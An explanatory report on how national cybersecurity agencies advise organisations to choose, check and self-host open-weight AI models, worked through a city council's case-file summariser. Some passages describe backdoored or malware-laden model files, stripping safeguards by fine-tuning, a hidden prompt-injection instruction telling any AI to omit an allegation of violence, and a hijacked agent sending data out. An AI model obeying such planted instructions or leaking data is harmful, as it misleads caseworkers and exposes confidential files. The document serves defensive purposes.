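# Cybersecurity agencies' advice on sourcing and running open-weight AI models

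## The agencies, their documents and the basic terms

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Organisations use such models to summarise documents, search internal files or write software, often because they would rather not send their data to another company. An organisation that does this has to choose a trustworthy copy of the model, check the files, keep the server secure and notice when something goes wrong, all of which an AI company would otherwise do for it. Since 2023, the national cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and several allied states have published advice on most of this work. The advice is spread over about a dozen documents, none of which deals only with open-weight models.

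A city council might consider using an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters to summarise its confidential case files for caseworkers. The council needs to know what it would be downloading before it can use any of the advice.

### Weights, open models and model hubs

A large language model produces text by running its input through a neural network, which performs a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, defines a weight in its *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) as the strength of the connection between two neurons, which training adjusts. Another number, the bias, is a constant that corrects the result at a given neuron. Weights and biases together are the model's parameters, though in everyday use "weights" covers both. ANSSI also distinguishes the model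 from the AI system, which includes everything else an application needs, such as the page where users type, the databases and the logs. The council would download a model but would have to build or buy the system around it.

Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes, so the council's model, with 32 billion parameters, takes up 64 GB. A copy compressed to four bits, or half a byte, per parameter needs only 16 GB but loses some quality. People other than the developer often make these compressed copies. At either size, the file is mostly numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) points out, in guidance on AI supply chains, that malware can hide in the weights of a large model, where antivirus software may not look.

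The usual alternative is a provider's service, in which another company runs the model and the council sends it text over the internet and gets text back. The provider keeps the weights, and it also repairs, updates and eventually retires the model. Self-hosting means running the model on servers that the organisation controls, whether owned or rented. The case files then stay on those servers, and the council has to repair, update and retire the model itself.

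Released weights also differ from a service in that nobody can recall them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, points out. The report treats this mainly as a danger, because users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data). The UK AI Security Institute likewise warns that people can do this quickly and cheaply. The council benefits in that no company can remotely alter or withdraw its copy, but this also means that no company can remotely fix it.

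Open-weight models are less open than open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code so that others can retrain them. Writers at BFH, the Bern University of Applied Sciences, say the difference affects how much a public body depends on others. It can run either kind of model on its own infrastructure, but if it has only the weights, it relies on others to train any future version. They add that even full openness does not make it independent, since training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power.

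The difference matters for security too. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends reproducible builds, among other measures. The developer releases the components with instructions, and the user assembles the model and compares checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) to confirm that the result is the right one. The council cannot do this with weights alone. It could in principle do it with a fully open model of 32 billion parameters, but it is unlikely to have the money or the machines for the training run. In practice it has to take the developer's word for what went into the model.

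The council would most likely download its 64 GB from a model hub, a website where anyone can upload or download models. The best known is Hugging Face. A hub page usually carries the weight files, some settings and a description written by the uploader. Large laboratories, students, hobbyists and occasionally criminals publish there. CERT-FR's *L’IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a threat report from ANSSI's incident-response centre, warns that some openly available models that write software may be malicious or compromised, and may open a hidden way into the user's computer as soon as the user downloads them.

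### The agencies

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, writes technical guides for public bodies and companies and runs qualification schemes for cloud hosts and security auditors. BSI, the Federal Office for Information Security, is its German counterpart. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* page, BSI conducts basic research on AI and develops AI requirements, test criteria and testing methods.

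The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises government, businesses and the public. It is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other three agencies are also signals intelligence agencies or part of one. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) gathers foreign signals intelligence and publishes its security advice through its Australian Cyber Security Centre. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, or Cyber Centre, is part of the Communications Security Establishment Canada, which describes the centre as the federal government's operational and technical lead for cyber security. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals intelligence agency, and its Artificial Intelligence Security Center produces guidance on AI security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian US agency, often co-signs the NSA's guidance.

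The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. Their cyber agencies routinely publish together. France and Germany are outside the alliance, and their agencies tend to publish alone, with each other, or with European and G7 partners. The British and Canadian agencies publish with both groups.

### The documents, 2023 to 2026

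Later guidance builds on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK NCSC and CISA led and released on 26 November 2023. More than 20 other organisations collaborated on it, according to SecurityWeek's *US, UK Cybersecurity Agencies Publish AI Development Guidance*, and ANSSI says in its 2024 guide that it signed the document. The guidelines cover four stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They are mainly for providers of AI systems, including those who build on other people's components. A council that builds a summarising tool for its own caseworkers on top of a downloaded model is a provider in this sense. The advice is general, such as securing the supply chain, making the safest setting the default and telling users which risks remain. The Australian Signals Directorate still refers readers to the guidelines for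 anything about AI development beyond the supply chain.

Two more specific texts came out in April 2024, two weeks apart. The NSA's AI centre published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the joint deployment guidance, on 15 April. The centre's partners were CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of the other four Five Eyes countries, according to the law firm MLT Aikins' notice *CISA releases guidance on deploying AI systems securely*. *Five Eyes agencies publish report on AI security*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the guidance covers AI systems that an organisation deploys but somebody else designed and developed. This is close to the council's situation.

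ANSSI's guide followed on 29 April, with 35 numbered recommendations covering training, deployment and production, the phase in which people use the system. Summarising documents is the first use case in its scope. The guide leaves out two subjects that would matter to a council with case files. ANSSI considers privacy and the protection of personal data outside its expertise, and it refers readers to other bodies on the quality of the model's answers.

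The 21 January 2025 version of BSI's *Generative AI Models* (2025) is an overview of risks and countermeasures for companies and public authorities that are considering using generative AI. It covers image and video generators as well as language models, and BSI updates it continuously. ANSSI published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a short risk analysis, a few weeks later for the Paris AI summit. Nineteen agencies from 18 countries co-signed it, including BSI, the UK NCSC and the Cyber Centre, but no American or Australian agency.

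Agencies from the Five Eyes countries published *AI Data Security* (the joint data guidance) in May 2025. In August, ANSSI and BSI published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, which covers systems in which no component trusts another by default. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* (the joint supply-chain guidance) on 16 October 2025 and revised it on 5 March 2026. It covers downloaded models more fully than any other document in the group, and has a separate part on what can be wrong with a model and what to do about it.

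The first of two additions in May 2026 was the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It covers agents, meaning systems in which a model takes actions through other software with little supervision. The six Five Eyes agencies that wrote it advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice does not cover a tool that only returns a summary for a caseworker to read. It would apply if the council let the same model file documents or send letters by itself, and work with confidential case files would not count as non-sensitive.

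The second addition is the AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a list of a model's components, such as its base model, data sources and software. BSI published the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed with a set of minimum elements, which it calls voluntary. According to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), BSI and its Italian counterpart, ACN, negotiated the text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the agencies call such a list "not sufficient" without tools like vulnerability scanners.

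The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has also published advice. Its early information sheet, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), introduced the technology and its risks in July 2023. Its primer, *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*, is more useful for the council. It advises organisations to prefer "vetted, signed and well-maintained models" and to keep an AIBOM. The primer is undated, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) referred organisations to it in a June 2026 statement. Britain has an AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, and the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* sets out the practical steps.

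| Date | Document | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Nov 2023 | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | UK NCSC and CISA, with more than 20 others, including ANSSI |
| 15 Apr 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (joint deployment guidance) | NSA, CISA, FBI; ASD; Cyber Centre; NCSC New Zealand; UK NCSC |
| 29 Apr 2024 | *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (ANSSI's guide) | ANSSI |
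| 21 Jan 2025 | *Generative AI Models* (BSI's report) | BSI |
| Feb 2025 | *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* | ANSSI, with 19 agencies, including BSI, UK NCSC and Cyber Centre |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* (joint data guidance) | Agencies from the Five Eyes countries |
| 11 Aug 2025 | *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* | ANSSI and BSI |
| 16 Oct 2025, revised 5 Mar 2026 | *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* (joint supply-chain guidance) | Australian Signals Directorate; Cyber Centre; UK NCSC; NCSC New Zealand; NSA; Japan's NCO; South Korea's NIS; Singapore's CSA |
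| 4 Feb 2026 | *L’IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (threat report) | ANSSI, through CERT-FR |
| 1 May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian Signals Directorate; CISA and NSA; Cyber Centre; NCSC New Zealand; UK NCSC |
| 12 May 2026 | Minimum elements of a software bill of materials for AI | G7 agencies, including BSI, ANSSI, Italy's ACN, CISA, UK NCSC and Canada's CSE |
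| Undated, in use by June 2026 | *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions* | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |

### Where open-weight models come in

Eight agencies signed the supply-chain guidance, but ANSSI and BSI did not. There is little reason to read this as a disagreement. Four of the eight (the British, Canadian, South Korean and Singaporean agencies) had co-signed the French paper of February 2025 together with BSI, and its checklist already included secure file formats for models and an integrity check on model files before loading. However, a French or German council that reads only what its own national agency has signed will miss the most detailed text on downloaded models.

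France's guide is also getting old. ANSSI's threat report of February 2026 still refers readers to the April 2024 guide for recommendations, although ANSSI notes in the guide's opening pages that it reflects the threats known at the time. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page, which covers the agency's publications up to late May 2026, lists no separate guide to open-weight models. The guide's age matters less than one might expect, because its advice can apply to newer technology. For instance, the threat report warns about weak points in the Model Context Protocol, a standard created after April 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. The guide's recommendation on securing plugins and other connections fits that standard well enough.

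Vocabulary is a bigger obstacle, because searching these documents for "open-weight" turns up little. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer to "pre-trained models", ANSSI to a model that a third party has trained, and the French threat report to models available as open source. The full title of BSI's study *Security of AI-Systems* includes the phrase "provision or use of external data or trained models". The nearest heading in the guidance on agents is "third-party components".

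These headings class very different suppliers together as third parties, from a company that sells the council a finished AI product to a stranger who uploaded a file to a hub last week. Much of the supply-chain guidance on third parties assumes the supplier is a company. It recommends discussing security early, writing requirements into the contract, securing audit rights and having the supplier report incidents. This is of little use when the council simply downloads a model, because it would have no contract and possibly no one to call. The council can still choose whom to download from and take measures that don't need the supplier's help, such as checking files, testing the model and monitoring its behaviour.

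So the council has to combine advice from several documents. ANSSI's guide is strong on hosting. The supply-chain guidance is the most thorough on choosing and checking a model, and the Canadian primer is a shorter companion to it. The deployment guidance covers the server, and the data guidance covers the data the council later feeds into the model.

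## Whether the agencies advise against open-weight models

The agencies' guidance sets conditions on using open-weight models, mostly about where a model comes from and how to check it, but does not tell organisations to avoid them. In their main guidance and warnings from 2025 and 2026, the agencies take no position on whether developers should publish the weights of very capable models. Their warnings about malicious files on model hubs can be mistaken for opposition to the hubs themselves. The council mainly needs an answer about use. Publication will matter to it in a few years, when it wants a newer model and needs some developer to still be publishing weights.

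### Australia's change of wording

Of the agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate has come closest to a general warning about open models, in one sentence of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), the October 2025 edition of the supply-chain guidance. It wrote that AI's supply-chain risks can be "more pronounced" when an organisation takes open-source models or data from public websites. In the March 2026 edition, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies replaced that sentence. They now describe using models and datasets prepared by others as "beneficial", but warn that these may already be compromised or carry supply-chain risks of their own.

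According to the old sentence, an organisation that took open-source models from public websites ran a greater risk than one that did not. The new sentence covers any model trained by somebody else, including one the council might buy from a company under contract, and it does not rank the sources. So "beneficial" is not praise for open-weight models in particular.

Several other passages changed at the same time, and they help in judging what the new sentence means.

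| Subject | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by others | Open-source models from public websites can make risks "more pronounced" | Using pre-trained models is "beneficial" but can bring in existing compromise |
| Training data from outside | Data from open sources needs extra thought about accuracy and security | Collecting data and acquiring it each need thought, in varying ways |
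| Choosing a model | Use trusted and reputable providers where possible | The same, and look for details of training data, safety evaluations and bias testing, preferably in an AIBOM |
| Content from the web | Treat all of it as untrusted | The same |
| Testing a model | A short passage on testing and monitoring together | A separate passage on performance testing, at the start and throughout the model's life |
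| Survey results on AI data leaks | "Around 65%" of organisations affected | "The majority" of surveyed organisations affected |

The Australian Signals Directorate also published a list of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Its entry for the introduction, which used to contain the sentence about open-source models, is just the word "Clarifications". The list gives no reason for the new wording.

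The same revision also removed a reference to open sources from the passage on training data, so the editors probably stopped singling out open material on purpose. The survey figures became vaguer too, which suggests ordinary committee editing, since seven more agencies had to agree to the text and specific claims are harder to agree on. Perhaps one of the seven objected to the remark about open-source models, or perhaps somebody noticed that the danger comes from loading a stranger's file, whatever its licence. Nothing the agencies have published shows which explanation is correct.

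The March text does not show that the agencies now consider open models safer. If "Clarifications" is accurate, the Australian agency did not think it was changing its advice. The practical measures support this, because an organisation that downloads a model has more to do under the March text than under the October one. The October sentence also does not represent the stated view of all eight agencies, because seven of them signed only the later version.

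### French and German advice on other people's models

ANSSI's advice on use is stricter in tone. In its 2024 guide, ANSSI warns that untrusted third parties can train a model to react unexpectedly to a particular query, which is one way to plant a backdoor. To reduce the risk, it suggests auditing the model or keeping it out of critical applications.

ANSSI writes only that these "could be" among the measures an organisation takes, although the passage sounds like a rule when quoted alone. It is part of the description of possible attacks and leads up to the recommendation to carry out a risk analysis. It also applies to any model from an untrusted third party, so it covers a closed model from an unknown company as much as an open one.

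ANSSI says explicitly when it wants something prohibited. It recommends forbidding insecure file formats such as pickle, and banning staff from sending sensitive data to public online tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepL. The ban on sending data to public tools would apply to a caseworker who pasted a case file into one of those services, but not to one who used a downloaded model on the council's own server.

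The council still has to decide whether its summarising tool is a critical application. ANSSI does not define the term in that passage, but elsewhere in the guide it lists actions that an AI system must not carry out automatically because they are critical to the business, including bank transactions, publishing content and anything with a physical effect on people. Summarising a file for a caseworker who also reads the original is not one of these actions. The answer is less clear if caseworkers decide from the summary alone whether a child needs protection. The council would then have good reason to treat the tool as critical, and to audit the model or do without it.

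CERT-FR's February 2026 warning about malicious open-source models covers only models that specialise in writing software. It does not directly cover a model that summarises text, though the council's files need checking anyway. The same passage warns about attackers who publish malicious software packages under names that an AI has made up, hoping programmers will install them. Few readers would take that warning about public software collections as an argument against open-source software, and the warning about coding models should not be read as an argument against open-source models either.

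CERT-FR also reports that ANSSI has observed limitations or elements of censorship built into some AI models from the start, but adds that the subject is outside the agency's remit. It does not name the models, say whether they were open or closed, or give any advice on the problem. The council would therefore have to check for censorship itself, by comparing summaries with the original files. For example, if a case file describes why somebody fled a particular country, a model that its developer trained to avoid that country's politics might leave the most important part out of its summary.

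BSI has warned specifically about models that people share on public platforms. According to heise online's *BSI: AI enables "unprecedented quality" for phishing attacks*, BSI's 2024 research paper on AI and cyber threats reports cases of malware encrypted in a neural network's parameters with hardly any loss in the model's performance. BSI adds that malicious code can also hide in trained models that circulate widely on certain platforms. This worries BSI because so many organisations are rushing to adopt AI.

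In the same paper, BSI declined to draw a general conclusion about whether open-source products are more or less vulnerable than closed ones. BSI was discussing software in general, so this is weak evidence of its view on models, but it fits the agency's usual approach. Its report on generative AI models (BSI, 2024) includes a table that matches each countermeasure to the risks it reduces, which suggests that BSI expects its readers to use the technology.

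The British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies and the NSA signed the March 2026 supply-chain text, and so endorsed its conditions. CISA did not sign it, but did sign the joint deployment guidance, which assumes that an organisation may run a model somebody else built. The agencies therefore broadly agree that the council may use an open-weight model, provided that it is careful about the source and does the checks.

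### The June 2026 warnings and the question of release

The security case against releasing the most capable weights is that the developer loses control over how the model is used. A company that offers its model as a service can refuse requests, watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but attackers who download the weights can train away the refusals and run the model on their own machines, where nobody sees what they ask. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) makes a version of this argument, citing the hacking ability that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, showed in OCCULT, a set of tests by the American research organisation MITRE. It argues that such models let more people automate attacks and carry them out on a larger scale, particularly by speeding up malware development and making it easier to deceive people. It also finds gaps in how the EU's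 AI Act and the accompanying code of practice address the problem.

The agencies agree that AI makes attacks easier. On 22 June 2026 the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page statement to business leaders. They write that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. They expect frontier models, the most advanced ones, to change both attack and defence within months rather than years.

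In the statement, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies address all their recommendations to defenders. They advise organisations to connect fewer systems to the outside, install security updates faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, limit who has access, rehearse their response to a breach, and use AI in their own defence. They also call on vendors to act, and want secure design to become standard practice. The statement does not mention open-weight models, and the agencies do not ask any developer to delay or restrict a release.

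Some press coverage went further than the statement. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies: Frontier AI models will reshape cybersecurity faster than expected*, the agencies were warning that models able to cause havoc were "months away" from being publicly available. The months in the statement refer to how soon frontier models will transform hacking and defence, and the agencies do not forecast when the public will get them. A publicly available model need not have open weights, since a company can sell access to a closed one. How soon attackers could download a comparable model depends on how far open models trail closed ones, which the UK AI Security Institute estimated the following month.

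BSI issued its own warning at about the same time. Fame Systems' *AI Is Making Cyberattacks Faster and Cheaper* (2026) dates it to late June. Silicon Saxony's fuller account, *Dresden Institute for Data Protection: The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Cybersecurity* (2026), quotes BSI as writing that AI "significantly reduces the effort, time required, and barriers to entry" for attacks. BSI's advice resembles that of the Five Eyes: know which systems are exposed, patch quickly, improve detection, and maintain basics such as backups and multi-factor authentication. Neither account mentions open-weight models.

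BSI's view of the threat had changed a great deal by then. In 2024 its president, Claudia Plattner, told heise online that the agency expected no significant breakthroughs in AI in the near future, and BSI thought it unlikely that AI agents would soon be able to break into any system unaided. Two years later, BSI said AI was putting "previously viable defense assumptions" under considerable pressure, as quoted by Silicon Saxony. As far as these accounts show, BSI did not add a view on open-weight models.

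Several later statements that seem relevant to release are about other matters, as is a slightly earlier one from April 2026. In that statement, BSI said it expected Claude Mythos, a closed model that finds software vulnerabilities, to have significant consequences for the threat situation. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) reports that BSI was in contact with Anthropic, the developer. In October, Plattner criticised the leading AI providers for being lax about cybersecurity, as reported in *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026). The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) adds that she considers the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient.

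The American advisory of 8 September 2026 is the easiest to misread as advice against open-weight models, because it names companies that are well known for them. NSA (2026) announced it with the FBI and CISA. The agencies accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and reports that the agencies accuse them of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since 2024. The accusation concerns how these companies obtained their models' abilities, not the publication of the resulting weights. It is also separate from some governments' decisions to ban models by country of origin.

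In Germany, the public concern about releasing open models came from politicians. On 3 August 2026, BSI and the domestic intelligence service said they expected increasingly capable models to worsen the cyber threat, according to *Behörden warnen vor wachsender KI-Cybergefahr* (2026). They also saw opportunities, according to ntv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026). The same day, *Sicherheitspolitiker warnen vor Risiken offener KI-Modelle* (2026) described alarm among Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens about the growing power of freely available models. Those alarmed included Marc Henrichmann, chair of the parliamentary panel that oversees the intelligence services.

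### How much the agencies know about attackers' use of open models

The agencies' evidence of attackers using AI comes mostly from closed services; heavy use of open-weight models might have led them to take a position. Many of the examples in the French threat report involve Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT. CERT-FR repeats Google's finding that groups linked to several states used Gemini in 2023 and 2024, including at least twenty linked to China and ten to Iran. It also describes Promptflux, malware that uses Gemini every hour to rewrite its own code so that security software will not recognise it.

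Google could count these groups because their requests went through its servers, but nobody can do that for a model that runs on an attacker's own computer. CERT-FR acknowledges a similar difficulty in judging attackers' progress just by watching how they interact with their targets. It also reports that criminals sell unrestricted chatbots such as WormGPT for about a hundred dollars a month, but does not say which models these run on. So the small number of open-weight cases in the agencies' reports is poor evidence that attackers rarely use open models.

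In February 2026 CERT-FR considered most AI systems, whether sold by companies, published openly or traded by criminals, too limited to find unknown software flaws quickly and in large numbers. It did not treat the open ones as a special danger. Closed models, rather than open ones, soon made its assessment of what AI could do outdated, as BSI's reaction to Mythos in April shows.

### The agencies and their governments' support for open models

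The French, German and British governments have all encouraged open models in some form. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has invested in Mistral, a Paris company that built its reputation on open-weight models. In 2025 the British government announced Meta-funded fellowships for engineers to build public-sector tools with open-source AI. The European Commission went further in a 2026 press release, urging organisations to start using the AI they already have access to, including open-source models, to find and fix vulnerabilities. It added that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, will promote partnerships with open-source communities.

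The Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a German research centre for public-sector computing, found in a study that most language models in the federal administration run on the administration's own hardware. The centre considers the risk to Germany's digital independence manageable, because officials can replace the models with little to moderate effort and do not depend on an outside provider to keep them running.

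In June 2026, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from offering its Mythos and Fable models to foreign users, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anthropic then froze nearly all access to them worldwide. This gave European politicians another reason to want open-weight models. A motion in the German parliament called it a wake-up call and demanded "AI made in Europe". The motion is not government policy, and European AI need not be open. But a council with a copy of its model's weights would still have the model if a foreign government changed its export rules.

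Some people might see the agencies' warnings as quiet dissent from all this. Officials cannot easily contradict their ministers in public, but they could express doubts through a warning about malicious downloads. The Australian sentence of October 2025 and CERT-FR's warning about coding models both single out open-source models. And if AI lowers the barriers for attackers, as BSI and the Five Eyes agencies write, a powerful model that anyone can download should lower them further.

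The agencies are more likely just advising people on how to use these products safely. Their warnings about downloads are meant to protect the person downloading, and an agency can consistently want developers to publish weights and users to check them. The June statement does not ask the makers of closed models to hold anything back either, so the agencies' silence on release is not specific to open weights. ANSSI's remark on censorship shows that it is careful about its remit. Plattner has criticised AI companies in public, and if she thought publishing weights was a serious mistake, she had a good opportunity to say so in October.

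Government support for open-weight models is also limited, which leaves agencies less policy to dissent from than it may seem. A government that invests in Mistral or runs models on ministry hardware has not committed itself to the release of every future model, no matter how good that model is at hacking. An agency could back everything described here and still want the most dangerous weights kept private.

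For the same reason, the agencies' silence does not necessarily mean they approve. They may advise ministers in private, and they may not yet be able to judge which models are too capable to release. Johannes Schätzl, the Social Democrats' digital policy spokesman, wants the government to strengthen BSI and research institutions so that they can carry out their own analysis of what models can do, according to osna.fm's *German Security Experts Warn of Strategic Risk*. BSI could then give much better advice on which weights, if any, developers should withhold.

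## Deciding where to run the model

An organisation that accepts the agencies' conditions still has to decide whether to run the model on its own computers or someone else's. Self-hosting keeps data more confidential but takes more work, so the choice depends mainly on how sensitive the data is and how well the organisation can run a server.

### The three options

The council could send its case files to a provider that runs the model. It could instead rent a server with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips large models need to run at a useful speed) from a cloud host and install an open-weight model on it. Or it could buy such a server and keep it in its own building. Renting and buying both count as self-hosting.

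The British Department for Business and Trade's *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025) describes a real case of running models in a rented cloud. Some of the department's teams already used open models from platforms such as Hugging Face, but only on ordinary processors, which cannot handle more powerful models such as Meta's Llama. The department therefore set out to run models in Amazon's cloud, on GPUs that Amazon owns and operates, inside a private network that is separate from the public internet and admits only authorised users.

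| | Provider's service | Open-weight model on a rented cloud | Open-weight model on own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data | The council and the provider, within the limits of the contract | The council; the cloud host could technically reach the data, but the model's developer could not | The council and any contractor who maintains its servers |
| Who controls versions | The provider, which can change or retire a model | The council | The council |
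| Who patches | The provider | The host patches the underlying machines; the council usually patches the operating system and the software that runs the model | The council patches everything, including GPU drivers and firmware |
| Who watches for abuse | The provider watches its service; the council watches its staff's accounts | The host watches its platform; the council watches how people use the model | The council alone |

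When a provider updates its model, the summaries may leave out different things, so a council that tested the tool in March might have to test it again in May. If the council ran its own copy, the model would change only when the council chose to update it.

To spot misuse, a provider normally has software, and sometimes staff, examine what its customers send, so the council would give up some privacy for that protection if it used one. Running the model on its own server would preserve that privacy, but if someone stole a caseworker's password and summarised a hundred files overnight, nobody would notice unless the council checked its own logs.

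### The case for self-hosting

ANSSI is the strictest of the agencies about providers' services. Recommendation R34 of its guide bans putting sensitive data into public AI tools. The ban extends to personal data such as contact details, so it covers every case file the council holds. ANSSI explains that customers often have only the provider's word that their data is kept confidential and separate from other customers' data, and that most services use what customers send to improve their models. Business contracts often rule out this use, but the council would still have to take the provider's word that its data is kept confidential and separate.

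BSI warns that text can leak on its way to a provider, and that the provider may read it or train on it. How likely this is depends on the provider's internal policies, terms of use and applicable data protection rules. The risk extends to everything the model can access, so using a tool that also manages somebody's email puts that email at risk too. BSI used a language model to help translate its own report into English, and saw no confidentiality problem because it was going to publish the text anyway. The council's case files are far more sensitive.

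The UK NCSC's most direct advice on self-hosting is in *ChatGPT and large language models*, a March 2023 blog post by two of its technical directors, David C and Paul J. They advise against putting sensitive information into public chatbots because the provider receives and stores queries, although models did not automatically learn from one person's question and repeat it to the next, as is commonly believed. The provider might later use the queries for development, lose them to hackers or publish them by accident. It might also be bought by a company with a different approach to privacy. For a private model from a cloud provider, the post tells organisations to study the terms of use. It says a self-hosted model may be suitable for organisational data after a security assessment, but is likely to be "highly expensive".

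That warning about cost is out of date for a model the size of the council's. The compressed 16 GB copy could serve one or two caseworkers at a time on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. More users or the uncompressed version would need more hardware, but staff time is likely to be the council's larger expense.

Self-hosting can also settle where the data is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to be aware of data that may be sent, processed or stored in a foreign location, and to confirm which vendors can access it and how they use it. This is easy to establish if the server is in the council's basement, but on a rented cloud it depends on which data centre the council picks and where the host's administrators work. *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation*, an article on the trade site Compare the Cloud, argues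 that using a Chinese developer's online service involves a restricted transfer of personal data under UK data protection law, while running the downloaded weights on the organisation's own infrastructure does not. Governments that restrict Chinese AI apps out of concern for users' data are also responding to risks from the online service.

None of this requires the council to own its hardware. In R11, ANSSI recommends hosting that matches the project's security needs, particularly for confidentiality and integrity, at every stage from training to use. It considers a model as sensitive as the data it was trained on. The model the council downloaded contains none of the council's data, so the case files and summaries determine how secure the hosting must be. If the council later fine-tuned the model on case files, the weights would also be confidential.

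R14 deals with public clouds, which several customers share. ANSSI recommends a host with SecNumCloud, its own security qualification, if the data is sensitive, if the system's effect on the organisation is critical, or if the users are not trusted. Any one of these is enough, and the council's data is clearly sensitive. (A government circular adds an obligation for French public administrations.)

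In R34, ANSSI objects to services that the customer does not control, yet in R14 it accepts a SecNumCloud host, which the customer does not control either. The difference is that a SecNumCloud host has had to meet published security requirements, so the customer does not have to rely only on the host's promises. By the same reasoning, a provider's service that ran entirely inside a SecNumCloud-qualified cloud might be acceptable for case files, although ANSSI does not discuss that arrangement.

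Canada's advice is more neutral. In its information sheet on generative AI, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests asking whether the task needs AI, and then whether an in-house tool would be more valuable than a third-party product. It also advises organisations to avoid putting personal information in prompts. Taken literally, this would stop the council from summarising case files on any server, including its own. In its later list of ten actions, the Centre asks organisations to "classify and minimize" personal information in prompts, which is more workable. The council could remove names and addresses before a file reaches the model, wherever the model runs.

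The NCSC's newest advice supports local models for a different reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the advice's four levels of network restriction. At the lowest level an agent has unrestricted network access, and at the highest it has no external access and uses a locally hosted model. A model on a provider's servers needs an outgoing connection, which a faulty or hijacked agent might use to send data elsewhere. With a local model, the organisation can close that connection. The council could do the same for its summariser, which needs nothing from the internet to summarise a file.

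### What self-hosting leaves unsolved

Where a model runs doesn't affect whether its weights are sound. A backdoor planted in the model will still be there if the council runs it on a server in a locked basement, and any malware hidden in the files would arrive with the download.

Self-hosting makes the problem worse in one respect. If the council loads a malicious model file itself, the code runs on the council's server, which also holds the case files, rather than on a provider's computers. If that server can reach the internet, the code could send out the files the council was trying to protect.

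Self-hosting also does not protect against hostile text in the files themselves. BSI explains that language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from other text, so a model may follow an instruction in a document it was only supposed to summarise. For instance, somebody could send the council a letter with a hidden instruction for any AI system to leave out an allegation of violence.

Far more of BSI's countermeasures apply to a council that self-hosts a model than to one that subscribes to a service. BSI divides responsibility for them among developers, operators and users. A council that subscribes is mostly a user, while one that self-hosts is also the operator. BSI also counts anyone who configures a model for a specific use as a developer.

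Lawyers face much the same decision, since they hold other people's confidential information and rarely employ AI engineers. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, says that firms running their own generative AI tools are responsible for secure configurations and strong access controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that AI chips bring their own drivers and firmware, which give attackers more to target. Securing the server is ongoing work, so the council should budget for it before buying anything.

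### Benefits of hosting and benefits of open weights

People often credit open-weight models with advantages that come from where the model is hosted. Some developers will license a closed model to run on a customer's own hardware, which would also keep the case files in the council's building. Many companies offer open-weight models as an online service, and if the council used one of those, the provider would see every file even though the weights are open.

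The council needs control of the hosting to keep text from outsiders, choose the country where the model runs, set how long logs are kept and disconnect the model from the internet. Open weights let the council keep a version for as long as it likes, test it repeatedly and move it to another host. It would keep some of that freedom even with a provider's service, because several companies may offer the same open model and the council could switch between them.

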